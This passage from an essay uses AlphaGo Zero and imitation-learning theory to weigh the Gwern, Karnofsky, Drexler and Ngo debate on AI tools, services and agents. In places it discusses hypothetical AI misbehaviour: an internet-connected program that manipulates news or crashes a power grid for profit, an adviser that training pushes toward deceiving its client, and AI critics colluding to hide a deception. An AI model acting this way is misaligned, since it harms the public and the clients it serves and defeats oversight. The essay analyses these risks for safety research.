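Visit counts can also mislead. If the search in the example had stopped at 10, 5 and 1 visits, the target for C would have been 6%, lower than the network's original 10%, even though C looked best. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) proves that the counts approximate the policy with the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty for departing from the network's priors. The penalty shrinks as simulations accumulate. A program can calculate this policy directly, and Frankston and Howard's version of the formula would give C 36% at that point in the example. In the 2020 experiments, a variant of AlphaZero that used the exact policy reliably beat the original,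 especially with few simulations.

The loop can stall if the search runs too few simulations. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search doesn't visit every move available in the current position. Progress in self-play therefore depends on a search that finds better moves than the network already suggests.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was capturing stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups of stones alive and surrounding territory, and at 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles going on at once. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things people learn about Go. Gwern's footnote was right that a program can learn ladders by exploring, but playing millions of games against itself was a slow way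 to learn something a teacher can explain to a beginner.

### Three places where the program acts

AlphaGo Zero makes choices at three points, and people who call it an agent may have any of them in mind.

AlphaGo Zero chooses what to compute during its search, such as which move to examine first. This choice affects only which positions get computing time and what numbers end up in the search tree, since the simulated moves happen on an imaginary board. Gwern counts choosing what to compute as an action, and he expects a system to benefit from controlling that choice.

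The benefit of redirecting the search as it goes along is uncertain. Frankston and Howard built a search that instead divides the simulations in advance according to the network's priors, so in the example C would get about a tenth of them however well it was doing. They accept that this is a disadvantage. But giving up some control over what to compute lets the computer evaluate positions in large batches, and their networks became as good as those trained with the usual search in about a third of the time. Their search still uses the values it finds when it finally ranks the moves, and they tested it only on Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, which are much smaller games than Go.

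AlphaGo Zero also generates its own data. Each move in a training game determines the next position, and so shapes the data that later networks learn from. The choice of moves has more lasting effects than the choice of what to compute, because it changes the parameters. Silver and colleagues report that the training ran without human intervention. But the program played both sides on a simulated board, and its moves affected nothing outside the game apart from using electricity and computing time.

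Finally, AlphaGo Zero plays moves in matches. These are its only choices that affect anyone else, because an opponent has to answer them, and their direct effects end with the game. Karnofsky's rule that a person should carry out the action applies naturally to this step and hardly at all to the other two. Nobody would want to approve 1,600 simulations per move, or every move in 4.9 million practice games, and there would be no safety reason to do so.

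AlphaGo Zero would have learned just as much if DeepMind had never entered it in a match against another player after training. Drexler bases his reply on this separation between learning a skill and using it.

### How an imitator's mistakes compound

The theory behind Gwern's footnote explains why a program might need to generate its own data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, prove the result that he cites there. If a program that copies an expert from recordings makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into, then over $T$ steps

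$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the program's policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert's, and $J$ is a policy's expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1.

For a 200-step task and a program that errs once in a thousand steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 40, so in the worst case the program could waste the equivalent of 40 of the 200 steps. Doubling the task's length would quadruple the bound to 160.

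That is an upper limit, and the loss is often much smaller. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an exact formula, which they credit to Kääriäinen, for one bad case, a program whose answers stay wrong after one slip until a second slip happens to correct them. With the same figures, this program makes about 18 mistakes on average, compared with 0.2 for a program that recovers at once.

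Their solution, called DAgger, lets the learner make its own mistakes and then asks the expert about them:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, then

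$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When $u$ is 1, the example gives a bound of 0.2 instead of 40. When a mistake costs five steps to repair, it gives 1. But if one mistake can ruin all 200 steps, $u$ is 200 and the bound is back at 40. Practice on one's own mistakes helps when there is a way to recover from them. It also takes enough practice to get the error rate that low in the first place, and the full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant to the bound.

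In one experiment, a program learned to play *Super Mario Bros.* from a near-optimal planning program. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learns from a tree search. It trains on positions from games played using the search. The finished program also uses the search when it plays, so the training positions resemble those it will face in a match.

Anthony and colleagues note that one version of their algorithm would reduce to DAgger if its expert never improved. In Hex, they first trained a network on 100,000 moves chosen by an ordinary tree search, then added three batches of 100,000 from positions that the latest network had reached. The extra batches made the network 120 Elo points stronger, and it won 87 of 162 games against the search it was copying. Some of the gain may have come from having four times as much data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of using the network's own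 positions.

They then put the network inside the search, and the combination beat the original search in 97% of games. The bounds above limit how far a learner can fall behind its expert, so they don't cover this step, in which the expert itself improves. The theory therefore explains why AlphaGo Zero should learn from positions like those it will meet, but surpassing human play depends on the search improving along with the network.

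### How well the theory has held up

Later work has weakened the case against plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that an imitator can do much better if it trains on the logarithm of the probability it gives each expert action, the same kind of term as the second one in AlphaGo Zero's loss. Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct for a given $\varepsilon$. But with this training and one policy for all steps, the number of recordings needed grows only in proportion to $T$ when every step has its own reward, and doesn't grow with $T$ when the total reward has a fixed range.

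Go is a game of the second kind, because a player who makes 40 bad moves can still lose the game only once. Comparing 40 with 0.2 therefore makes imitation look worse than it has to be in Go. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches can't improve on plain imitation in general.

Their main results assume that the learner can copy the expert exactly. AlphaGo Zero's network probably can't, since without search it plays about 2,100 Elo points below the complete program. They say the analysis extends to imperfect learners, but an imitator that can't match its expert will still make mistakes and have to deal with them.

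Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, recover an advantage for DAgger by counting the single situations the expert has to label, rather than whole games or journeys as Foster and colleagues do. Their learner can ask about one situation from each attempt. They prove that this beats plain imitation when mistakes are easy to recover from and getting an answer about the learner's own situation takes little more effort than getting a recorded one. On several of four simulated robot-control tasks, their method did at least as well as plain imitation with half as many answers, though it gained less on the easier tasks. Self-play fits the condition on effort well, because a search takes about 0.4 seconds however the program reached the position.

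The same problem arises when a small language model learns to copy a larger one. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) shows that errors can grow quadratically in the worst case for a student trained only on its teacher's text, because an early mistake leads it into text the teacher would not have written. Developers now commonly have the student write the text and the teacher supply the target probabilities. *CoRD* (2026) notes that companies train production models this way, but finds that the student's predictions are 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher's partway through the teacher's text than in its own. Training the student on its own text leaves most of that gap, so a learner's own behaviour, though useful as data, doesn't cover everything it may encounter.

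### Why the theory doesn't favour autonomy in use

These results compare the situations in the training data with those the system will face, and they don't depend on who carries out the action after training. If a person follows every suggestion a program makes, the program faces the same situations as if it had acted alone, so the same training suits both cases.

If a person sometimes overrules the program, the best data comes from the two working together. A navigation program whose users often miss turns should practise giving directions after missed turns, and it would get little of that practice by driving perfectly on its own. DAgger allows this with an option for the expert to keep control part of the time while the program gathers data.

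Supervision can also limit the damage when mistakes compound. In the 200-step example, the program makes a first mistake in about one run out of five. If a supervisor notices and gets it back on course within five steps, the expected loss is about one step, compared with 18 in Kääriäinen's example. But the supervisor has to recognise the mistake, and few people, if any, could have done this for AlphaGo Zero. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether human approval would help a superhuman system. The theory does show that Gwern's argument for learning from one's own actions is not a reason to remove people afterwards.

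It does give some support to letting a learner act during training, and how risky that is depends on where the training takes place.

### A perfect simulator and a clear result

Silver and colleagues list everything about Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero. The most important item is the complete rules of the game, which let the program compute which moves are legal, what position follows from each one, and who has won at the end. It can therefore play out any line and get an exact result.

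DeepMind had to choose a scoring rule with some care, because under the conventions people use, the score isn't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. It used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training and search, and Chinese rules for the matches. The two were close enough that a program trained on one could win under the other. A hospital that wanted to train a program to make patients healthier would find it far harder to choose a score that a computer could calculate and that still matched what the doctors intended.

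MuZero later learned its own model of the rules for planning, but it still needed the real game to practise in and to find out who had won. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms and has found a new way to multiply matrices. Matrix multiplication is very different from Go, but a computer can check the result in both.

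If a program can only practise in the real world, having an expert control it part of the time would reduce the danger, but the program would get less practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

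## The reply that game programs are bounded services

Drexler made the separation between learning a skill and using it part of a much larger theory. He developed the theory at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in documents he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, while DeepMind was moving from AlphaGo to AlphaZero. He mentions Go only briefly, listing "beating Go masters" last among the tasks that AI services already perform, after translating languages, steering cars and recognizing faces.

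If a champion Go program is a bounded service, like translation software, then AlphaGo gave people no new reason to expect AI systems with plans of their own. How well AlphaGo Zero fits that description depends on how one defines a service and which part of the program one looks at.

### Tasks, clients and limits

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver limited results with limited resources in a limited time. One of his main examples is Google's translation system, which takes in a sentence and returns a translation. It has no goal beyond that, however much it might learn about the world.

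The definition doesn't exclude agents. Drexler counts a self-driving car's driving as a service, even though the passenger doesn't approve each turn of the wheel. He is arguing against what he calls an AGI agent, a single opaque system that would improve itself and pursue goals in the wider world. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning one system that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. He thinks a growing pool of services, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", could do everything people might want from an AGI agent, including building new services.

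AlphaGo Zero easily meets the definition. In a match it works for DeepMind and stops when the game ends. If programs count as clients, its practice games also have one, because they supply the training program with data. AlphaZero fits even better, because one algorithm produced separate players for chess, shogi and Go, and so provided the service of developing services. But a definition this broad can't show by itself that a system is safe. The case for safety has to rest mostly on the limits and on Drexler's claims about how such systems learn.

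### Where learning stops and playing starts

Suppose a brilliant scientist loses the ability to form long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and people would still call her intelligent. Drexler uses a case like this to argue that competence can exist without learning, even in people. He says AI developers routinely separate the two, since each version they release can be a fixed piece of software.

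He applies this to reinforcement learning in strong terms. The training algorithm performs no actions, and the trained agent learns nothing by acting.

The claim about the trained agent is correct for AlphaGo Zero, whose network weights don't change during a match, so it would learn nothing from losing a game.

The claim about the training algorithm fits less well. The step that adjusts the parameters doesn't play Go, but it needs data from games the program has played. Elsewhere Drexler lists running agents in an environment and recording the results among the actions of a reinforcement learning system. AlphaGo Zero alternated between playing and updating, and each improved network played the games that supplied the next data. So even though Drexler can separate a finished player from its training, the training itself still involves action. Any risk from what a learner might do during training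 depends on where it practises, which for AlphaGo Zero was a simulated board.

Drexler also thinks that people picture machine learning too much like human learning, in which each individual learns from its own experience. With self-driving cars, the manufacturer instead collects experience from the whole fleet, trains one system on it and sends the result to every car. A fleet of $N$ cars gathers a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car is $1/N$ of the total. When he was writing, Tesla was adding about 100,000 suitable cars a year.

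AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in a three-day training run. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, one copy would have needed about a minute per game and more than nine years to play them all. On average, more than a thousand games must therefore have been running at once. All the copies shared one network, and none of them learned anything separately.

AlphaGo Zero differs from a fleet of cars in where its experience comes from. Fleet learning uses what happens to customers. If one car in a fleet of $N$ makes a new kind of error and the manufacturer promptly corrects the cause, the chance that any particular car suffers that error is at most about one in $N$. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself. A mistake that self-play never exposed would remain in every copy, even after a defeat in a match, unless the developers intervened.

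Fleet learning gives Drexler an answer to Sutton and Javed, who think a frozen adviser would steadily fall behind a changing world. A developer can replace the frozen version whenever new experience justifies it, and test each new version before release. How well this works depends on how quickly the world changes and how long the tests take. A system that had to adapt within minutes to a situation no other copy had encountered would gain little from a later update.

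### Does AlphaGo Zero want to win?

In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that guides training, and the finished agent does its job without receiving any. Discussions of AI safety sometimes treat the system as seeking reward, much as a person might seek money, which Drexler calls a confusion.

One of his examples comes from DeepMind's work on agents that learn several Atari games. The games' scores were on such different scales that the researchers could not simply add them up as if they measured one kind of benefit, and had to keep adjusting the scores so that each game gave a useful learning signal. He also points out that training may include actions that lower the reward of one copy of an agent because they improve the data for all the copies.

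AlphaGo Zero does this in every training game, when it picks its early moves at random and adds noise to its search. A player whose only goal was to win the current game would have no reason to do either.

The value estimate is a problem for Drexler's argument, because the search uses it to look for moves that lead to a predicted win. Nobody scores the program during a match, but it still aims at winning, which is what the score measured in training. A network that reacted to each position without estimating the result or searching would support him better. AlphaGo Zero tries to win in a fairly ordinary sense of the word, although it does not pursue the training signal itself.

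That remaining difference matters because a system that sought the reward signal would have a reason to tamper with the scoring, while a system that tried to win on the board would gain nothing by it. But Drexler's point about reward shows only that people can't infer a system's goals from the fact that it was trained with reinforcement learning, not that the system has no goals.

### What keeps the program on the board

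Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told Drexler that even a very narrow goal could justify an enormous project. A machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess might turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised this idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that many final goals give an agent reasons to preserve itself, improve its abilities and acquire resources.

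Drexler accepts this for goals that reach indefinitely into the future, but not for bounded tasks. He argues that a translation system that paused to acquire more computers would only waste effort. Designing a racing car for maximum speed leaves no room for a load of passengers, and in the same way, if developers penalise wasted resources, stronger optimization will remove such behaviour and leave components no spare time to plan for world domination.

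AlphaGo Zero has never tried to acquire computers, but Drexler's explanation doesn't quite account for this. The program's goal does end with the game, but more computing power would help it win that game, so Minsky's argument could apply even to a goal with a deadline. Training didn't teach the program to use less computing power either, because the number of simulations per move was fixed and the loss function has no penalty for computing time.

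A simpler explanation is that the program can only place a stone or pass, and its search covers only positions of stones on a board. It cannot represent a computer or act to get one. Its behaviour therefore does not show what a system that understood data centres and could send emails would do with the same goal.

Drexler rightly doesn't want safety to depend on ignorance, since a perfect translator would need to know psychology, chemistry and history. He argues that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow job, because the translator uses what it knows only to turn one text into another. A Go program has narrow knowledge and narrow actions. Neither example covers a system that combines broad knowledge with a wide choice of actions, as one running a company would.

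He himself describes one such system, a program trained by reinforcement learning that has full access to the internet and is rewarded for the money that flows into certain accounts. It could bet on falling share prices and then make them fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The program would learn by the same general method as AlphaGo Zero but would lack nearly everything that makes AlphaGo Zero harmless.

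### The parts inside the program

Drexler says that training a system "end to end", from raw inputs to final results, tends to produce a black box. But he doubts that anyone could usefully train a single black box to drive, chat and design new AI systems, because these tasks have different inputs and different measures of success. Separate components can also learn from wider experience. A system that had learned about people only from driving would seldom have seen a child chase a ball, which happens far more often in playgrounds.

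In a later chapter he treats Go as an example of two technologies working together. Neural networks guide Monte Carlo tree search, a traditional method that programmers write out step by step. He cites the 2016 version of AlphaGo, but the description also holds for AlphaGo Zero. People can set the number of simulations, read the visit counts and rate the network with the search switched off. DeepMind did this last test and found that the network was about 2,100 Elo points weaker without the search, which shows that much of the program's strength comes from a method whose workings anyone can look up.

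The history of the programs supports him less, because AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo but had fewer separate parts. Its remaining two parts, the network and the search, improve together, so developers couldn't have perfected one and then added the other. A car assembled from well-tested modules for vision, planning and conversation would be built quite differently.

### A different line between safe and dangerous

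Gwern defines an agent as a system that takes actions, so a self-driving car is an agent, and so is AlphaGo Zero in a match. If such systems become more common, Gwern can say that agents are winning and Drexler can say that services are, without either changing his mind about the facts. Drexler agrees that people will want AI systems that plan and act. His reply to the claim that agents will outcompete tools therefore mostly changes the terminology.

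The new terms are still useful because Drexler uses them to classify systems by the scope of their objectives, while Karnofsky classified systems by whether a person decides how to act on their calculations.

| System | Does a person decide on each action? | Does the objective stop at the task? | In Karnofsky's terms | In Drexler's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Yes | Yes | Tool | Service |
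| AlphaGo Zero in a match | No | Yes | Agent | Service |
| An adviser rewarded for how its client's life turns out | Yes | No | Tool | Liable to manipulate the client |
| A program rewarded for money in an account, with the internet at its disposal | No | No | Agent | Dangerous |

The adviser is the interesting case, because Karnofsky expected a tool to have no motive to deceive. Suppose a client gains 10 by following a plan and nothing otherwise. An honest description of the plan persuades the client half the time, and a misleading one persuades the client 95% of the time. If developers train the adviser on the client's average gain, message $m$ scores

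$$P(\text{accept}\mid m)\times 10$$

The honest message gets 5 and the misleading one 9.5, so training favours the misleading one, even though a person still makes every decision. Drexler's remedy is to score advice by the results that would follow if the client accepted it. Both messages then score 10, so misleading the client no longer raises the score. He warns that competition may still favour advisers with perversely appealing messages. Gwern's YouTube example suggests he is right to worry, since the recommender's makers were pleased that it could lead users somewhere new.

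Drexler also has an answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that people couldn't check a superhuman plan. They could have several different AI systems propose plans and others look for flaws. A deception would succeed only if all the critics cooperated, and he thinks developers can make this very hard by using many systems with different training and information and no memory of previous rounds. A frozen Go program meets the last condition because it has no memory of previous games. But a copy of AlphaGo Zero would be a poor critic of AlphaGo Zero, because both would have the same gaps. The scheme needs systems that really differ, and critics whose objections a person can judge.

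### Would anyone need a general agent?

Drexler concludes that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". He argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. People will keep wanting new services, but separate services could handle the design, building and testing of each new system. The collection of services could then keep improving without any one system that improves itself. If the collection can do whatever an AGI agent could do, and also lets people compare rival proposals and test parts separately, an AGI agent would only add risk.

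The weak step is the assumption that the pool of services would do the same work as well and as efficiently. Gwern denies this, saying that a system can do more as it controls more layers of its own operation. AlphaGo Zero improved on AlphaGo by merging parts, which slightly supports his view. But nobody has used Go to compare a general agent with a pool of services, and it's hard to see how they could.

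Drexler weakens his own conclusion in two ways. He thinks people will probably build AGI agents anyway unless someone actively prevents it, because so many dream of doing so, and he admits that advanced services would make those agents easier to build. He also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

The second admission limits how much he can conclude from calling a Go program a service. Suppose developers extended AlphaGo Zero one step at a time, to games with hidden information, then to simulated businesses, then to a real business with a budget, first for a day and later for a year. They could describe each version as a bounded service for a client. At some point the system would become dangerous, and calling it a service wouldn't help anyone notice when. He acknowledges this when he calls for a better understanding of the conditions that create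 the risk.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the theory with Drexler several times, responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) the same month the report appeared. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that services would remain the best design after that. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weaker ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

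He notes that many machine learning researchers expect to reach superhuman AGI by training agents in simulated worlds with reinforcement learning. Humans became intelligent by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way, and these researchers hope to repeat that. People might then use the agents as services, but the agents wouldn't have the limits that Drexler's theory predicts.

AlphaGo Zero is a precedent for the training method, but it provides little evidence about the kind of agent the method would produce. Its simulated world contained one task and did not reward a general habit of gathering resources or outliving rivals, whereas one rich enough to teach general intelligence might well reward both.

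Drexler's report had partly anticipated this. He agrees that human-like learning may be necessary for general intelligence, but denies that human-like skills bring human-like goals. If open-ended training did produce a troublesome agent, he argues, developers could use it to make smaller systems that kept the ability to learn but left out the dangerous knowledge and aims. The developers would have to know what to leave out, and they would be learning this from a system they already distrusted. Drexler also thinks this kind of training has special risks. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose makers trained it to form emotional bonds with users and to keep conversations going as long as possible.

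Ngo's other main objection is that many tasks don't divide neatly. His example is writing his comments, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how the understanding and the writing could be split between two services. He is open to AI made of modules but objects to the requirement that people specify or at least understand what each module does, because systems that learn their own internal structure were already beating systems that people had designed. Without that requirement, he points out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

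Nobody specified what happens inside AlphaGo Zero's network, and it plays far better than programs built on human Go knowledge, which supports Ngo's point. But the network passes only two things to the search, a list of move probabilities and a prediction of the winner, and people chose and understand both. That fits Drexler's view, which accepts opaque parts as long as people know what goes in and out of them. So they disagree about how large the opaque parts of a competitive system would have to be. In Go, one part covers a single move. If the smallest workable part of a business adviser covers the firm's whole strategy, knowing what goes in and out of it will offer little reassurance.

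Ngo adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed similar abilities, combining them would save effort, especially if the combined system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. In 2019 the game programs were evidence for keeping services separate, since AlphaZero had to be trained from scratch for each game.

He also asks who would coordinate the services. A system trained to combine them for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a plan for a very long time, and if it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the coordinator was a fixed schedule that set how many games to play and when to test a new network. The schedule posed no danger, but it was sufficient because the run repeated the same few steps. A pool of services carrying out a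 year-long research programme would need a coordinator with judgement. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well divided systems compete.

Ngo reports that he and Drexler agree on one danger, which Drexler considers more relevant than other threats. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep them, and the services may merge into one system with an open-ended instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler's view is hard to reconcile with his expectation that senior decision makers will keep their authority, unless the danger comes from the minority who don't.

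Even if services come first, Ngo thinks technical researchers should mostly study unified agents, though he is less sure of this than of the rest. He expects such agents to overtake the services eventually and thinks they are much more likely to cause a catastrophe. As an illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 points removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. He acknowledges that the conclusion would change if research on services were much easier.

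### Drexler's second thoughts after language models

OpenAI's GPT-2 appeared a month after Drexler's report. After GPT-4 became available, Drexler reviewed the report and judged that its theory still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had foreseen.

Language models were evidence for his view of learning. They had acquired broad knowledge of the human world from text, with little or no practice at acting in it, so developers seemed to have less need for the simulated worlds that Ngo described. He thought that giving such a model some extra reinforcement learning for a particular task was less hazardous than having an agent acquire all its general knowledge that way. AlphaGo Zero, which learned everything by acting, now looked unusual.

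Language models fitted Drexler's views on structure less well. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This is close to Ngo's prediction about shared faculties. Drexler replied that generality makes specialisation easier, since a developer can adapt a general model to a focused role with some further training or just a suitable prompt. But in 2019 he had also argued that packing everything into one agent would be needlessly complicated, and he now accepted that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

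He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones.

Drexler also observed that a language model may have no goals of its own and yet play the part of a system that does. Depending on the prompt, it will carry out a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest. This makes the lack of a bright line more of a problem. In 2019 one could hope to tell whether a system was a service from what its developers had trained it to do, but with a language model the answer may depend on the user's prompt. No input will make AlphaGo Zero do anything but play Go, so tests on game programs can't show how much protection a bounded role provides when a system is capable of leaving it.

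### Societies of agents

Researchers at Google have taken up the idea that general intelligence need not be a single system. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (March 2026) argue from the major transitions in evolution that the familiar picture of a single, titanic mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay the DeepMind Institute published in September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also draw on biology, from the first multicellular organisms to human culture. They suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model.

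This is close to Drexler's forecast about organisation. He wrote in 2019 that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations and that broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones. The essay doesn't independently confirm that such systems will prevail, because an analogy with evolution shows at most that cooperation among many units has been powerful before. Cells and people also had no designer who could choose between one big unit and many small ones.

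The parts of the society differ as well. Drexler's optimism depends on stable components with known tasks, which developers can test before release. In the commentary *Agent networks*, Neely (2026), a governance adviser in Sydney, quotes the essay's description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude". On this view, what looks like one agent is a temporary combination of models, tools and stored information that changes with the situation. The essay attributes the intelligence of the whole to the rules, procedures and feedback that connect the parts, and argues that a good arrangement can often outperform a nominally smarter single model.

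If that is right, testing the parts will not be enough. Drexler argued that a group of agents need not behave like one agent with one goal, since its members can compete and criticise each other. But he also expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, and thought that dangerous agents could emerge from simpler systems under evolutionary pressure. Developers have less time to notice such problems when an assembly keeps changing. Neely concludes that a regulator can't inspect such an assembly, but can ask who designed the layer that coordinates it, what that layer is allowed to do and who is responsible when it does something nobody intended.

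## Experiments that compare acting with predicting

Drexler separates learning a skill from using it, while Gwern expects that systems that act will become better even at prediction. Researchers can use games to test parts of this dispute. They can train two programs on different data, or switch off one program's search, and count each program's wins.

The experiments measure how much a program benefits from learning from its own games and from searching during later play. None of them compares a program that plays its move with one that only recommends it, because both would choose the same move.

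### What self-play added to AlphaGo

In 2016 DeepMind's reinforcement-trained policy won more than 80% of its games against one trained only to imitate human moves, although the imitative policy guided the search better. The reinforcement-trained policy, playing without search, also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. Silver and colleagues compare this with 11% for the best earlier network trained only on human games.

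That contrast makes self-play look better than it was, because the 11% comes from an older network that some of the same researchers published in 2015, not from the imitative policy that self-play started from. The imitative policy won about 55% of its games against a version of Pachi running four times as many simulations.

A tournament between partial versions of AlphaGo gives a clearer picture. Each version ran on one machine and had five seconds per move.

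| Version of AlphaGo | Learned from | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Human games | 1,517 |
| Policy, tree search and fast playouts | Human games | 2,416 |
| The same, plus the value network | Human games and self-play | 2,890 |

Search added 899 Elo points to AlphaGo's rating before the program had learned anything from self-play. The value network, which learned from self-play, added another 474, and the complete program won 95% of its games against the version without that network.

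The version that had learned only from people was already far stronger than Crazy Stone, the best rival program, which was rated 1,929. But Fan Hui, a professional, was rated 2,908, and based on these ratings that version would win about one game in 18 against him. Self-play probably raised the program to his level.

DeepMind first trained the value network on human games, and it memorised their results. Its average error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the 29 million positions from 160,000 human games amounted to far fewer independent examples. DeepMind then had the reinforcement-trained policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. When the network was trained on these positions, its average error was 0.226 on them and 0.234 on new ones.

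So self-play helped here mainly by providing a lot of data, and a much larger archive of human games might have done the same. Better training methods could also have helped. In 2017 DeepMind used the same human games but avoided the memorising problem by training one network to predict both the move and the winner, and giving little weight to errors about the winner.

### A human teacher and a searching teacher

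DeepMind used that 2017 network in a more direct comparison. It trained two networks with the same design, one on the human games for three days and the other through self-play with search, as in AlphaGo Zero. It then gave both networks a tree search and had them play.

On a separate collection of professional games, the human-trained network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play network was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to train.

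It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of those professional games. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network did, but their table of results shows it with the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177 for the network that had never seen a human game. Always guessing an even chance would give an error of 0.25. If the table is right, the network that had never seen a human game was better at predicting how human games end. That would be a striking example of a predictor that improved by acting, as Gwern expects.

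His argument is weaker when applied to predicting people's moves. Learning from play makes a program better at whatever its score measures, and AlphaGo Zero's score didn't measure how well it copied people. Research on chess shows the same thing. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Maia-3 to predict the moves of players on the website Lichess. It predicts 57.1% of moves correctly without search. The previous best system, more than four times as large, got 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. Search can add hundreds of Elo points to a player's strength, but it added only 0.2 percentage points to the older system's accuracy in predicting people's moves.

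The comparison in Go also changed more than the source of the games. The human-trained network was trained on strong amateurs' games, using only the move each player chose. The self-play network was trained on more games, 4.9 million, by a much better player, and on how the search had divided its visits among all the moves. Because of these differences, the result can't show whether it mattered that the network had played the games itself.

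In another test, DeepMind compared network designs by training four networks on the last 2 million games of a finished AlphaGo Zero run, so none of the four generated its own data. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The complete AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. Much of that gain may therefore have come from the better network design rather than from replacing human games with self-play.

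### Learning StarCraft from recordings

A program learns offline when it has only a fixed set of recordings, and online when it gathers new experience as it improves. The most thorough comparison uses StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map and have roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained several programs on the same 1.4 million human games, which amount to over 30 years of play by the top 22% of players. The researchers had the programs play new games only to measure their strength.

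| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,380 |
| Imitation, with extra training on games won by top players | 1,485 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, best version without search | 1,563 |
| Imitation and value prediction, with search during play | 1,578 |
| AlphaStar (2019) before online learning | 1,545 |
| AlphaStar (2019) after online learning | 2,968 |

The best offline program gained 198 points over plain imitation, while AlphaStar gained 1,423 from online learning. Comparing the two AlphaStar versions is fairer than comparing AlphaStar with the newer programs, because the two versions used the same approach until the online stage, while the newer programs had to learn all three of the game's factions with one network. But the final AlphaStar also used several orders of magnitude more computing power than the offline programs, and nobody knows how much of the difference would remain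 if an offline program used as much.

The failures in the offline experiments are more informative. In preliminary experiments, Mathieu and colleagues tried to run AlphaGo Zero's cycle on the recordings, with the network repeatedly learning to copy its own search. The policy soon collapsed to a few actions with overestimated values. Search helped when they used it only during play, raising one program's rating from 1,425 to 1,578. But when they trained a new network on the search's choices and searched again with that network, the result was worse than after the first round.

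They suspect that the search chose actions unlike those in the recordings, and that the value estimates for such actions could be far too high. An online learner would try such an action, lose, and lower its estimate. The recordings contained no such games, so nothing corrected the error.

A second method, which adjusts the policy towards actions that turn out better than a value estimate predicts, failed in a similar way. The program improved for a while and then got worse when that estimate was for the new, changing policy, but the improvement lasted when the researchers kept an estimate based on how the human players did. All their successful programs first estimated how people play and how well they do, and then improved on that play once.

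These failures are better evidence for Gwern's learning argument than any of the Go results. They suggest that a program can improve on recorded play by one step without acting, but needs fresh results to keep improving. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained only one model for each setting, and a better offline method might avoid the collapse. One reason they studied offline learning is that online learning takes so much trial and error that it is unsuitable and unsafe for many real uses.

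### How much of the skill depends on search

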